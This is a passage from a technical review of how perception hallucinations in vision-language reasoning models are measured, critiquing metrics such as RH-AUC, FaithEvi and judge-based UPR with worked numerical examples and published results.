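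Suppose a model's rescaled reasoning and perception scores at three reasoning lengths are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.3), so its perception gets worse as its reasoning improves. The area under the curve between the first two points is 0.6/2 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.54, and the area between the last two is 0.4/2 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.22, which gives an RH-AUC of 0.76.

The table gives the published results for nine reasoning-trained models. "RL" means reinforcement learning alone, and "SFT+RL" means supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Accuracies are percentages, and token counts are averages over the perception questions.

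| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7 | 121.9 | 43.8 | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT+RL | 50.6 | 133.7 | 42.5 | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 131.2 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT+RL | 55.7 | 162.9 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 110.4 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT+RL | 59.2 | 187.7 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
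| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 139.6 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 139.6 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models balance reasoning and perception better, and that reinforcement learning alone gives a better balance than both training stages together. Ocean-R1, the only model here in two sizes, fits the conclusion about size. OpenVLThinker is an exception to the conclusion about training, since it had both stages and still scored above ThinkLite-VL. Liu and colleagues also argue that the type of training data matters more than its quantity. MM-R1 scored 0.57 with 6,000 training examples, while R1-OneVision scored 0.46 with 157,000.

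### What RH-AUC leaves out

RH-AUC depends heavily on how values are rescaled. According to the published definition, rescaling makes models comparable, but the definition does not specify whether the lowest and highest values come from each model's own results or from all models' results combined.

The score depends on whose results set the scale. Suppose the model's reasoning accuracy is 40, 46 and 50% at the three lengths, and its perception accuracy is 60, 58 and 53%. If the scale comes from all the models, whose reasoning accuracy ranges from 40 to 50% and perception accuracy from 50 to 60%, these figures rescale to the pairs above and the score is 0.76. If the scale comes from the model's own results, its lowest perception accuracy, 53%, becomes 0 and the score is 0.66.

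Rescaling within each model hides how accurate a model is and how much its accuracy changes. A model whose perception accuracy fell from 60% to 59.8% and then 59.3% would also score 0.66, as would one that fell from 20% to 18% and then 13%.

Rescaling across models keeps those differences but makes every score depend on the other models in the comparison. It also lowers the scores of models whose reasoning accuracy changes little with reasoning length. If a model had 60% perception accuracy at every length, the best in the group, and its reasoning accuracy stayed between 49 and 50%, its curve would cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so its RH-AUC would be 0.1.

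The published scores fit rescaling within each model better than a shared scale. Ocean-R1-3B has a slightly higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B, even though its perception accuracy is more than 10 points lower and its reasoning accuracy almost 5 points lower. That would be surprising on a shared scale but still possible, because the accuracies in the table come from one reasoning length and RH-AUC covers several.

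On either scale, the formula also gives the same score of 0.5 to a model that loses all its perception to gain reasoning, moving from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and to one that improves at both, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The published scores, from 0.46 to 0.63, are close to this value, so they are weak evidence of whether a model trades one ability for the other. The score also doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning chains, because the formula sorts by reasoning accuracy.

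RH-AUC measures task accuracy on two kinds of question. It detects hallucination only through final answers, so, like POPE, it misses false steps in a chain that ends in a right answer. It can also count a chain as a hallucination when its perception steps are true but an inference is faulty. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, scored hallucinations in the chain and in the answer separately.

### Stopping the same chain early

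Tian and colleagues varied length more simply, by interrupting a chain of reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break and telling the model to answer at once. This let them compare different amounts of reasoning on the same question without steering the hidden states. They tested R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, all with 7 billion parameters, on two benchmarks that emphasise reasoning and two that emphasise vision.

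Accuracy rose early in the reasoning chain, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled most of the gain from reasoning. This supports the rise and fall that Liu and colleagues reported, but the fall is small.

GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. *HopChain* (2026) also found that perception errors were the most common failures in long chains. Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They give the recoverable share for perception errors as 32.35%, but elsewhere say that most perception errors were recoverable. Both statements would be true if 32.35% were a share of all errors, because that would equal 59% of the perception errors. Either way, a model with many chances to answer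 will sometimes be right by luck, and the researchers call the measure loose.

Showing the image again at four places in the reasoning chain raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. A model trained with rewards for judging visual claims correctly kept improving until the end of its chains, so longer reasoning does not have to bring a decline, even at 7 billion parameters.

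*Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2026) offers similar evidence, grouping answers by the length the model happened to write. On MMVP, Ocean-R1's score fell from 62.7% to 56.5% at 300 tokens, while a model trained to stay aligned with visual features improved with length. Ocean-R1's decline may have occurred because difficult questions lead to longer chains, but that would not explain the other model's improvement unless it wrote its long chains on different questions.

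Length may also be a proxy for another cause of hallucination. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that length itself does not cause the extra hallucinations, and point to the role of context. Ma and colleagues blame associative steps, as described earlier. A measure that counts responses with any hallucination will also rise with length even if the model perceives equally well throughout. For example, if 5% of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, a response with 5 claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a response with 20 claims has a 64% chance.

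### Newer and larger models

The pattern holds only in part for models released since Qwen2.5-VL. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) reports the broadest test, on 13 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, none of them trained for reasoning. Each model answered the same questions directly and after being told to think step by step. Each arrow in the table goes from the accuracy of direct answers to the accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

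| Model | RealWorldQA (perception) | HallusionBench (mixed) | WeMath (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2 → 65.9 | 72.0 → 69.6 | 58.3 → 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.2 → 66.8 | 70.4 → 70.8 | 65.8 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.7 → 67.6 | 75.0 → 73.0 | 73.0 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 65.1 → 60.7 | 63.7 → 69.9 | 35.5 → 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.8 → 69.8 | 70.7 → 75.5 | 58.2 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.5 → 72.0 | 73.0 → 76.6 | 57.8 → 74.4 |
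| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.3 → 74.6 | 74.8 → 78.1 | 66.0 → 79.4 |

On RealWorldQA, a reasoning chain lowered accuracy in six of the seven models, including the largest Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models. On HallusionBench, it hurt two of the three Qwen2.5-VL models but helped every Qwen3-VL model, so the Qwen2.5-VL results do not hold for newer models on every hallucination test.

Sammani and colleagues then lowered the limit on chain length from 1,024 tokens to 300 and concluded that models "lose focus" when they write more than they need. Their results for ordinary step-by-step prompting support this only weakly. On RealWorldQA, the shorter limit changed accuracy by less than 1 point in five of the six models and raised it by 2.2 points in the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On HallusionBench, it raised accuracy slightly in all three Qwen2.5-VL models and lowered it slightly in all three Qwen3-VL models. Many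 answers to such questions end before 300 tokens, so the limit often has no effect. Accuracy on RealWorldQA fell mostly because the models wrote a chain at all.

Accuracy fell more when models refined their own reasoning over several rounds. On RealWorldQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.2% to 48.0%, and the 72-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 49.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B lost about 6 points. Some of this loss may not come from perception, because models may treat a request to improve an answer as a sign that it was wrong. Extra computation did not always lower accuracy. When Qwen3-VL-32B wrote several independent chains and gave the most frequent answer, it scored 77.9%, slightly higher than when it answered directly.

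Qwen3-VL's "Thinking" version, which is trained to reason, and its "Instruct" version are easier to compare than models from different developers. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) examined how such pairs use text and images when they reflect on their own reasoning. With the image present, the Thinking version scored lower than the Instruct version on the paper's main measure, VUR, which uses a judge model to label the responses. The scores were 22.6% and 44.9% at 8 billion parameters, and 31.8% and 60.0% at 32 billion. In a third pair, from the Kimi-VL family, the difference was only 4.4 points. These results concern self-reflection, and a model that does badly at it could still describe the image correctly on its first attempt.

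Thinking improves the larger models' scores on tests of spatial reasoning. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 53.4 without thinking and 67.0 with it, and Gemma4-26B-A4B rose from 52.0 to 58.8. The smaller Gemma4-E4B dropped from 56.0 to 53.8, a difference within the variation between runs. These tasks require inference as well as perception, so higher scores do not show that perception became more accurate.

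There is little evidence on closed models. Sammani and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on RealWorldQA and MMStar and found that extra reasoning still lowered accuracy in some cases, but less than in the open models. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models with and without thinking, but on worlds described entirely in text. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate in reporting what the description stated from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate in predicting the consequences of actions from 20.1% to 25.2%. These results show that a strong model can reason at length and still accurately report what its input states, but because the test used no images, they cannot show whether a long reasoning chain weakens the use of visual tokens.

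## Scoring a chain by checking the objects it names

FaithEvi, the measure from Li, Xu and colleagues, checks each step of a reasoning chain against the image, but only for claims that an object is present. It needs no reference answer or human annotator, so researchers can run it on any chain.

### FaithScore, an earlier claim-by-claim measure

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores the long, free-form answers that vision-language models give to open questions. These answers mix description with commentary, and only the description makes claims about the image. ChatGPT therefore splits each answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical, a division close to the later one between perception and inference steps. It then breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, each covering a single object, count, colour, relation or other attribute.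 For example, "The red car is beside two dogs" would yield separate facts about the car, its colour, the number of dogs and their position. A vision-language model judges whether the image supports each fact, and the FaithScore is the share of facts it accepts.

Jing and colleagues compared each stage of FaithScore with human annotations of answers from two early open models. ChatGPT labelled 90.7% of 1,382 pieces correctly, and the best verifier, LLaVA-1.5, was correct on 85.1% of 1,380 facts. FaithScore correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.48), but clearly better than CHAIR did (0.17).

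LLaVA-1.5, the verifier, was also one of the six models evaluated, and it scored highest, at 0.857. A verifier may accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The next two models scored 0.836 and 0.809, so even a small bias toward its own answers could have changed the order.

### How FaithEvi computes a score

FaithEvi applies a similar idea to reasoning chains, but checks fewer kinds of claim. A helper language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives each step without the image and is prompted to list the nouns that name visible objects, leaving out adjectives, actions and abstract concepts. The procedure also skips introductory and concluding phrases.

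Two other models then look for each object in the image. One is CLIP, which encodes images and texts as vectors that a program can compare. Li, Xu and colleagues multiply the image vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the object's text vector $\mathbf{t}$ element by element and pass the result through a small trained network, the existence head:

$$c_p = \sigma\left(W_2\,\text{GELU}\left(W_1(\mathbf{v}\odot\mathbf{t})\right)\right)$$

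Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights, GELU is a standard non-linear function, and $\sigma$ maps the output to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers interpret $c_p$ as the probability that the object exists. The other model, GroundingDINO, is a detector that draws boxes around objects named in text. FaithEvi uses the confidence of its best box as $c_g$. Li, Xu and colleagues use both models because detectors become unreliable when objects are partly hidden or the scene is cluttered.

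The two confidences combine into one value per object, which two cut-offs then turn into a score:

$$c = 0.7\,c_p + 0.3\,c_g, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & c < 0.4 \\ c & 0.4 \le c \le 0.6 \\ 1 & c > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

A step's score is the mean of $f$ over its objects, and the chain score $F_{\text{chain}}$ is the mean of its step scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented chain of three steps.

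| Step | Object | Existence $c_p$ | Location $c_g$ | Combined $c$ | Object score $f$ | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bicycle | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.905 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | bus | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 1 | 0.743 (with the car) |
| 2 | car | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.743 (with the bus) |
| 3 | dog | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.178 | 0 | 0 |

$F_{\text{chain}}$ is therefore (1 + 0.743 + 0)/3 = 0.58.

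Because each step has equal weight, the score depends on how the model divides its text into steps. If the model had mentioned the dog in step 2 with the bus and the car, that step would score 0.495 and the chain 0.75, although the claims would be the same. The score also jumps at the cut-offs. An object with a combined confidence of 0.60 scores 0.60, but one with 0.61 scores 1.

Li, Xu and colleagues varied the 0.7 weight and the cut-offs when scoring RealWorldQA chains that their rewriting method, FaithAct, had already revised. The mean score ranged from 52.5% to 57.4%. They consider this a small effect, but they tested only one model, so the result doesn't show whether other settings would rank models differently.

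The published description leaves two details unclear. A step that names no objects has no mean, and it is unclear from the formula whether such a step counts as 0, counts as 1 or is excluded. It is also unclear whether the helper model reads the question together with each step, as described in the paper, or only the step, as in the appendix prompt. If the question were included, its objects would count again in every step, which would raise the score whenever the user asked about things that are present.

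### The yellow bicycle again

The chain about the yellow bicycle, which Li, Xu and colleagues use to motivate their work, shows what the procedure misses. The table assumes that both checks confidently find every object in the photograph, and that the rider is wearing a jacket and jeans.

| Claim in the chain | Extracted objects | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| The bicycle is yellow | bicycle | 1 |
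| There are no cars, only a yellow bus and a person riding a bicycle | cars, bus, person, bicycle | 1 |
| The bus has a certain design and size | bus | 1 |
| The person on the bicycle is wearing a jacket and jeans | person, bicycle, jacket, jeans | 1 |

The chain gets a perfect score of 1 despite two false claims. The helper model extracts only nouns, so it drops the colour and the word "no". The denial therefore counts as a correct mention of cars, as it would with CHAIR. A chain that correctly reported a black bicycle and two cars would also score 1, as would one that reported five cars.

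The checks might instead miss the cars, for example because the cars are small. The second step would then score 0.75 and the chain 0.94. The score would be lower only because the checks had made the same mistake as the model.

The procedure can also mark a true denial as wrong. If the model added the correct step "There is no dog in the picture", the procedure would extract "dog", fail to find one and give the step 0, lowering the chain's score from 1 to 0.8. Denials are common when users ask whether something is present, as in POPE. When scoring chains on POPE, Li, Xu and colleagues exclude the object named in the question, which avoids most of these cases. They don't describe doing this for other benchmarks.

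They acknowledge that FaithEvi mainly checks whether objects exist, and suggest adding checks for attributes and relations. Those checks would catch the colour error, but they would not fix how denials are scored unless the extraction also recorded whether a step affirms or denies that each object is present.

### Whether the existence head was tested on its training data

Even for existence claims, the score is only as reliable as its two checks, and the existence head has more influence than GroundingDINO. An object scores 1 when $c_p$ is above 0.86 and 0 when it is below 0.14, regardless of GroundingDINO's output.

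Li, Xu and colleagues trained the head on POPE's yes-or-no questions and report a test accuracy of 99.80%. Their appendix lists 9,000 items for training and 9,000 for testing. However, the usual version of POPE has only 9,000 questions, according to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025). POPE's three variants (random, popular and adversarial) each have 3,000 questions about the same 500 images. The same 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" appear in all three.

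The appendix links to LMMs-Lab's *POPE*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. In January 2025 that page listed two subsets of 9,000 rows each, "default" and "Full", and showed only a test split for "default". Li, Xu and colleagues say they trained on the three variants and tested on the released test set. The training and test data are most likely the same 9,000 questions arranged in two ways, though the paper does not list the items.

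The accuracy itself also suggests an overlap. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, not counting ambiguous cases. About 5.5% of all labels were therefore wrong, so a classifier that always gave the true answer could match at most 94.5% of them. The most accurate of the 17 open models they tested reached 90.5% on the original labels. To reach 99.80%, the existence head must reproduce nearly all the errors. It could have learned some of them from the annotators' habits, such as labelling a scooter as a motorcycle, but memorising the test items is a more plausible way to match almost every error.

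An overlap would leave the head's accuracy on new images unknown, though the head could still be useful, since CLIP already carries much of the relevant information and stayed unchanged during training. Li, Xu and colleagues tried the head on other images and call it reliable, but they give no figures. POPE's questions also cover only 80 object categories, while reasoning chains mention many objects outside them, such as jackets and jeans.

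The overlap would affect the chain scores on POPE too, because the head would have been trained on those images. Removing the object in the question only partly solves this, since each image has several other questions about objects that the chain may name.

### What the human validation covers

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested how well the helper model extracts objects from text. Twenty-five people judged the objects it had extracted from 50 snippets, producing 7,550 labels. They accepted 99.42% of the objects, and in 96.8% of cases an annotator accepted every object from a snippet.

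The annotators judged only whether the text mentioned each extracted object, so the 99.42% figure doesn't measure whether the objects were in the image. It also doesn't account for objects that the helper model missed. Because all 25 annotators judged the same material, the 7,550 labels cover only about 302 extracted objects.

The researchers acknowledge that they did no large-scale human evaluation of step or chain scores, which makes their results hard to interpret. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the average $F_{\text{chain}}$ over four benchmarks was 48.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 46.6% for InternVL3-8B and 45.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The researchers conclude that these models' reasoning is often only partly grounded in the image.

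Other results suggest that the measure accounts for some of the shortfall. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes a model describe what is visible before it interprets a social situation. Used alone, GroundingDINO confirmed 86.2% of the nouns in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions on one benchmark and 71.8% on another.

The two studies used different images, prompts and confidence thresholds, and a model may well describe a scene more accurately when that is its only task. Still, the gap is large for the same model and the same kind of detector. $F_{\text{chain}}$ could also fall when the model has invented nothing, because a chain may include nouns unfamiliar to the detector, correct statements that an object is absent, or steps that name no objects, so an average of 48% doesn't mean that half the objects in a chain are hallucinations.

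### No penalty for leaving things out

In the invented chain above, deleting the step about the dog raises $F_{\text{chain}}$ from 0.58 to 0.87. Removing a false claim is an improvement, but the model has not perceived anything new. It could then raise the score to 1 by deleting the uncertain car, which may be in the image. A chain containing only "There is a bicycle" would also score 1, but it would answer neither part of the user's question.

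$F_{\text{chain}}$ measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are right, but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes. Jing and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in FaithScore and recommend reporting average answer length alongside it. In their experiments, InstructBLIP scored 0.895 when its answer named one object and 0.662 when it named ten. Training a model on such a score alone would encourage it to name fewer objects.

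Li, Xu and colleagues also use deletion in a proof about FaithAct. They argue that its chains must score at least as high as those of ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with tool use, partly because dropping a poorly supported step cannot lower the mean. They also wrongly claim that dropping any step with a score below 1 raises the mean. This happens only when the step scores below the chain's average. Deleting step 2 of the invented chain, which scores 0.743, would lower $F_{\text{chain}}$ from 0.58 to 0.5.

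Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much this omission matters when comparing models. The study used text and data instead of images, and six models explained decisions in Formula 1 races from timing records. The records list all the relevant facts, so Santillana could calculate recall as well as precision and combine them in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows results for two of the models.

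| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In both languages, the model with the higher precision had the lower F1 score. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of all six models and the lowest F1. The English comparison is less reliable because a content filter blocked 71 of Grok's 207 questions. When Santillana explicitly asked five models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, so the omissions were not simply due to the prompt not asking for completeness.

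No complete list of facts exists for a photograph, so a measure of recall has to specify which facts matter. *VER-Bench* (2025) lists the visual clues needed for each question in its reference answers. GPT-4 then rates how fully a model's response covers those clues, a measure called Clue Coverage. For the bicycle question, the clues would be the bicycle's colour and the two cars, and a chain that never mentioned the cars would score lower. Unlike FaithEvi, this method requires someone to write the clues for every question.

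*From Scenes to Elements* (2026) instead compares a description with a list of visible elements that a model predicts. With structured evidence about the image, 92% of the elements that Qwen3-VL-8B cited were on the list, but it cited only 45% of the list. No element supported 68% of its sentences, so precision on cited elements can be high even when most sentences are unsupported. Errors in the predicted list would affect all three figures.

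### Checking attributes and relations

Models may also get claims about existence wrong least often. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on separate sets of questions about existence, attributes and relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that Li, Xu and colleagues scored with FaithEvi, had hallucination rates of 9.5% on existence, 27.8% on attributes and 27.0% on relations. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on all three, with 14.0%, 28.6% and 30.0%. Existence also had the lowest rate in seven other open models.

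These rates come from answers to questions that the researchers selected, some made harder by editing the images. They do not measure how often each kind of error occurs in a reasoning chain. But if chains have a similar pattern of errors, a measure that only checks whether the named objects exist in the image will miss most of the false claims.

Zhou and colleagues also propose two scores that break a response into claims. Their Breakdown Hallucination Rate is the share of claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. For their Structured Hallucination Rate, GPT-based judges extract the claims and rate the severity of each error from 0 to 1. Both scores can cover colours, positions and denials if the extraction keeps the whole claim. Both divide by the number of claims in the response, so, like $F_{\text{chain}}$, they do not penalise omissions.

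Specialised vision models can check some relations without a language model as judge. *RelCheck* (2026) uses RelTR, which predicts triples such as "person, riding, bicycle" from an image. *RelCheck* corrects hallucinations rather than scoring faithfulness, but an evaluator could use the same triples to check the relations in a chain. RelTR's vocabulary has 50 relations, including "next to", "riding" and "wearing", so it could confirm that the person in the photograph is riding the bicycle, but not that the bicycle is black.

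Checking more than objects usually requires a model that can interpret whole sentences, as in the Unfaithful Perception Rate of Uppaal and colleagues. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* applied both this approach and an object check to the same descriptions, 200 for each model and benchmark, so the two can be compared directly. GPT-5.2 split each description into claims about objects, attributes, positions, actions and counts and judged them against the image, while GroundingDINO checked only the nouns. Of the benchmarks, VAGUE tests whether a model understands ambiguous remarks about an image, and MoMentS tests whether it understands people's mental states in videos.

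| Model and benchmark | Claims accepted by GPT-5.2 (%) | Nouns confirmed by GroundingDINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VAGUE | 91.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAGUE | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o, MoMentS | 88.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MoMentS | 88.1 | 71.8 |

GroundingDINO gave lower scores in every row, even though it checked only the simplest claims. It may have missed objects that were there, or GPT-5.2 may have accepted false claims. The GPT-5.2 figures also exclude its uncertain verdicts, which probably raises them. On VAGUE, the two methods give different models the higher faithfulness score. GroundingDINO shares no parameters with the models under evaluation, so it is less likely to repeat their mistakes, but it cannot check claims such as whether two people are facing each other. GPT-5.2 can, but it is also a vision-language model and can hallucinate.

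## Scoring a chain with a judge model

Uppaal and colleagues calculate the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) with a judge model, a separate vision-language model that labels the steps of a chain. Unlike an object check, a judge can assess statements about colour and negative statements.

### How the judge labels a chain

The judge receives the image, the question and the reasoning chain, and first writes a short description of the image. Uppaal and colleagues added this stage so that the later labels would depend more on the image and less on the judge's expectations. The judge then treats each sentence as a step and labels it as perception or inference. It assesses only perception steps for faithfulness, marking a step as faithful if it accurately reflects the image and unfaithful if it misrepresents or contradicts it, whether or not the final answer is correct.

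In the researchers' example, the user asks which of two drawn solutions contains more solute. The chain starts by introducing a comparison, then gives 5 particles for solution A and 4 for solution B, and ends with A as the answer. The two particle counts are perception steps, and the researchers mark one of them as unfaithful.

The two faithfulness labels don't clearly apply to a step that the photograph neither shows nor contradicts, such as a claim that the cyclist was on the way to work. The paper's definition of an unfaithful step includes hallucinated detail, which would cover this claim, but the judge's prompt mentions only misrepresentation and contradiction. Different judges could therefore label such a step differently.

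### Averaging over chains

UPR is the share of perception steps that the judge marks as unfaithful:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

Uppaal and colleagues add up both numbers over a whole dataset before dividing. If one chain has 10 perception steps and another has 2, and each has one false step, the same labels give three different figures.

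| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled UPR | (1 + 1) / (10 + 2) | 16.7% | How often is a perception step false? |
| Mean of the chain rates | (10% + 50%) / 2 | 30% | What share of the perception steps is false in an average chain? |
| Chains with an error | 2 / 2 | 100% | How often does a chain contain a false perception step? |

Pooling gives the first chain five times the weight of the second. The mean gives every question the same weight, but it must exclude chains with no perception steps. Someone who will rely on everything in a chain, such as a doctor reading a model's account of a scan, needs the third figure.

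A model can lower its UPR by making more true statements. If the second chain added eight obvious ones, the pooled UPR and the mean would both fall to 10%, even though each chain would still contain one error.

Zhou and colleagues found that measures of fabrication can conflict in practice. Gemini models did badly on their measure that labels whole responses, because longer answers offer more chances for an error. On measures that divide by the number of claims, these models did not seem much more prone to fabrication than GPT models.

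### Agreement with human annotators

To validate the judge, Uppaal and colleagues drew 300 samples from MMEvalPro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, and had ThinkLite-VL-7B write the chains. Two annotators, both authors of the paper, counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in each chain. The researchers compared these counts with the judge's using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when their counts are unrelated. In the version they chose, $k$ raters score every chain:

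$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_{\text{chains}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{chains}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{error}}}$$

$MS_{\text{chains}}$ reflects how much the average count varies from chain to chain. $MS_{\text{error}}$ reflects how much the raters still disagree after the calculation removes each rater's general tendency to count high or low.

| Judge | ICC, perception steps | ICC, unfaithful steps |
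|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The apparently excellent agreement on step type is for the number of perception steps per chain, not for which sentences they are. Longer chains have more perception steps, and the longest chain had 17 steps, so two raters could produce similar counts while disagreeing about many individual sentences. Likewise, if an annotator marked only the second step as unfaithful and the judge marked only the fourth, the ICC would treat this as agreement because both recorded one error.

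Uppaal and colleagues consider any value above 0.6 acceptable, citing a guideline by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises that guideline as rating reliability moderate from 0.5 to 0.75 and good from 0.75 to 0.9, so 0.69 is moderate. Koo and Li also recommend reporting a confidence interval, which Uppaal and colleagues do not give. Treating 0.69 as an ordinary correlation over 300 chains gives an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.74. Claude 4 Sonnet's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is therefore weak evidence that Claude is the better judge.

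Having Claude 4 Sonnet describe the image first produced an equally small gain, from 0.66 to 0.69. Also asking it to justify its labels reduced the figure to 0.65.

Agreement also varied with the source of the question. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICC for unfaithful steps was 0.73 on MathVista questions but 0.56 on ScienceQA questions. For MMMU questions, one appendix table gives 0.82 and another gives 0.70, apparently for the same judge and prompt. The 0.82 may be a copying error, since it is identical to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's value in the same table.

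ICC(3,1) also does not reflect whether a judge is consistently too strict. The annotators found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps per chain, or about 18% of the perception steps. A judge that found exactly one more unfaithful step in every chain would have a perfect ICC with either annotator, but its UPR would be about 48%. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the absolute-agreement version too, because a gap between the two versions reveals a systematic difference between raters.

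Uppaal and colleagues describe the ICC as covering both annotators and the judge, but they do not report how well the annotators agreed with each other. If the ICC does combine all three raters, it partly reflects agreement between the two humans. For example, an ICC of 0.85 between the annotators and 0.61 between the judge and each annotator would give about 0.69 overall.

*SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, reports these comparisons separately. For the faithfulness of the reasoning, the agreement score was 0.443 between two humans, 0.488 between the judge and one human, and 0.574 between the judge and the human consensus. The paper concludes that the judge performs as well as human agreement allows. Low human agreement limits how high a judge can score, but it also means the comparison cannot show whether the judge is right.

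Some of the disagreement in *SpatialChain* arose because the judge and the annotators had different evidence. In 56 cases the judge gave a low score and the annotators gave a high one. The judge penalised chains that reached the right answer without using the annotated spatial relations, but the annotators saw only the image and found the same chains reasonable.

### What a few points of UPR can mean

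On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about photographs, UPR was 11.8% for OpenVLThinker, 8.4% for ThinkLite-VL, 8.2% for Ocean-R1 and 6.9% for MM-Eureka. All four are 7-billion-parameter models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If their chains average about three perception steps, each rate is based on roughly 1,000 steps, and the margin of sampling error is almost 2 points either way. The 0.2-point gap between ThinkLite-VL and Ocean-R1 is well within that margin. The 4.9-point gap between OpenVLThinker and MM-Eureka is too large to be sampling error alone, unless the false steps are heavily concentrated in a few chains.

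An ICC of 0.69 does not rule out such comparisons, because random disagreement about single chains largely cancels over hundreds of them. The greater danger is a bias that differs between models. If $p$ is the true share of false perception steps, $s$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of true steps that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured UPR} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 80 of 1,000 perception steps are false, and the judge flags 80% of the false steps and 5% of the true ones. It flags 64 false steps and 46 true ones, so the measured UPR is 11% instead of 8%, and 42% of the flags are wrong. If a second model is equally faithful but its writing style leads the judge to flag 7% of its true steps, its measured UPR is 12.8%. The 1.8-point difference between the models comes entirely from the judge's errors.

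If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the judge ranks the models correctly but understates the gap between them, by a quarter in this example. The validation cannot show whether $s$ and $f$ are equal across models, because all 300 chains came from ThinkLite-VL. To compare two models that differ by a few points, a researcher would need human labels for a sample of steps from each.

Percentage agreement would hide these problems because false steps are rare. The judge in the example labels 93.8% of the steps correctly, but a judge that never flagged a step would still reach 92%, and its UPR would be zero.

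### Judges that follow the text

A judge can misread the image, or it can read the image correctly and still accept a chain's false claim about it. To separate these errors, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed a visual detail in a correct response, such as a colour or a count, and checked whether judges still preferred the original. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not prefer the original in 30.5% of cases. It also answered a direct question about the image incorrectly in 14.0% of all cases, and answered it correctly in the other 16.4%.

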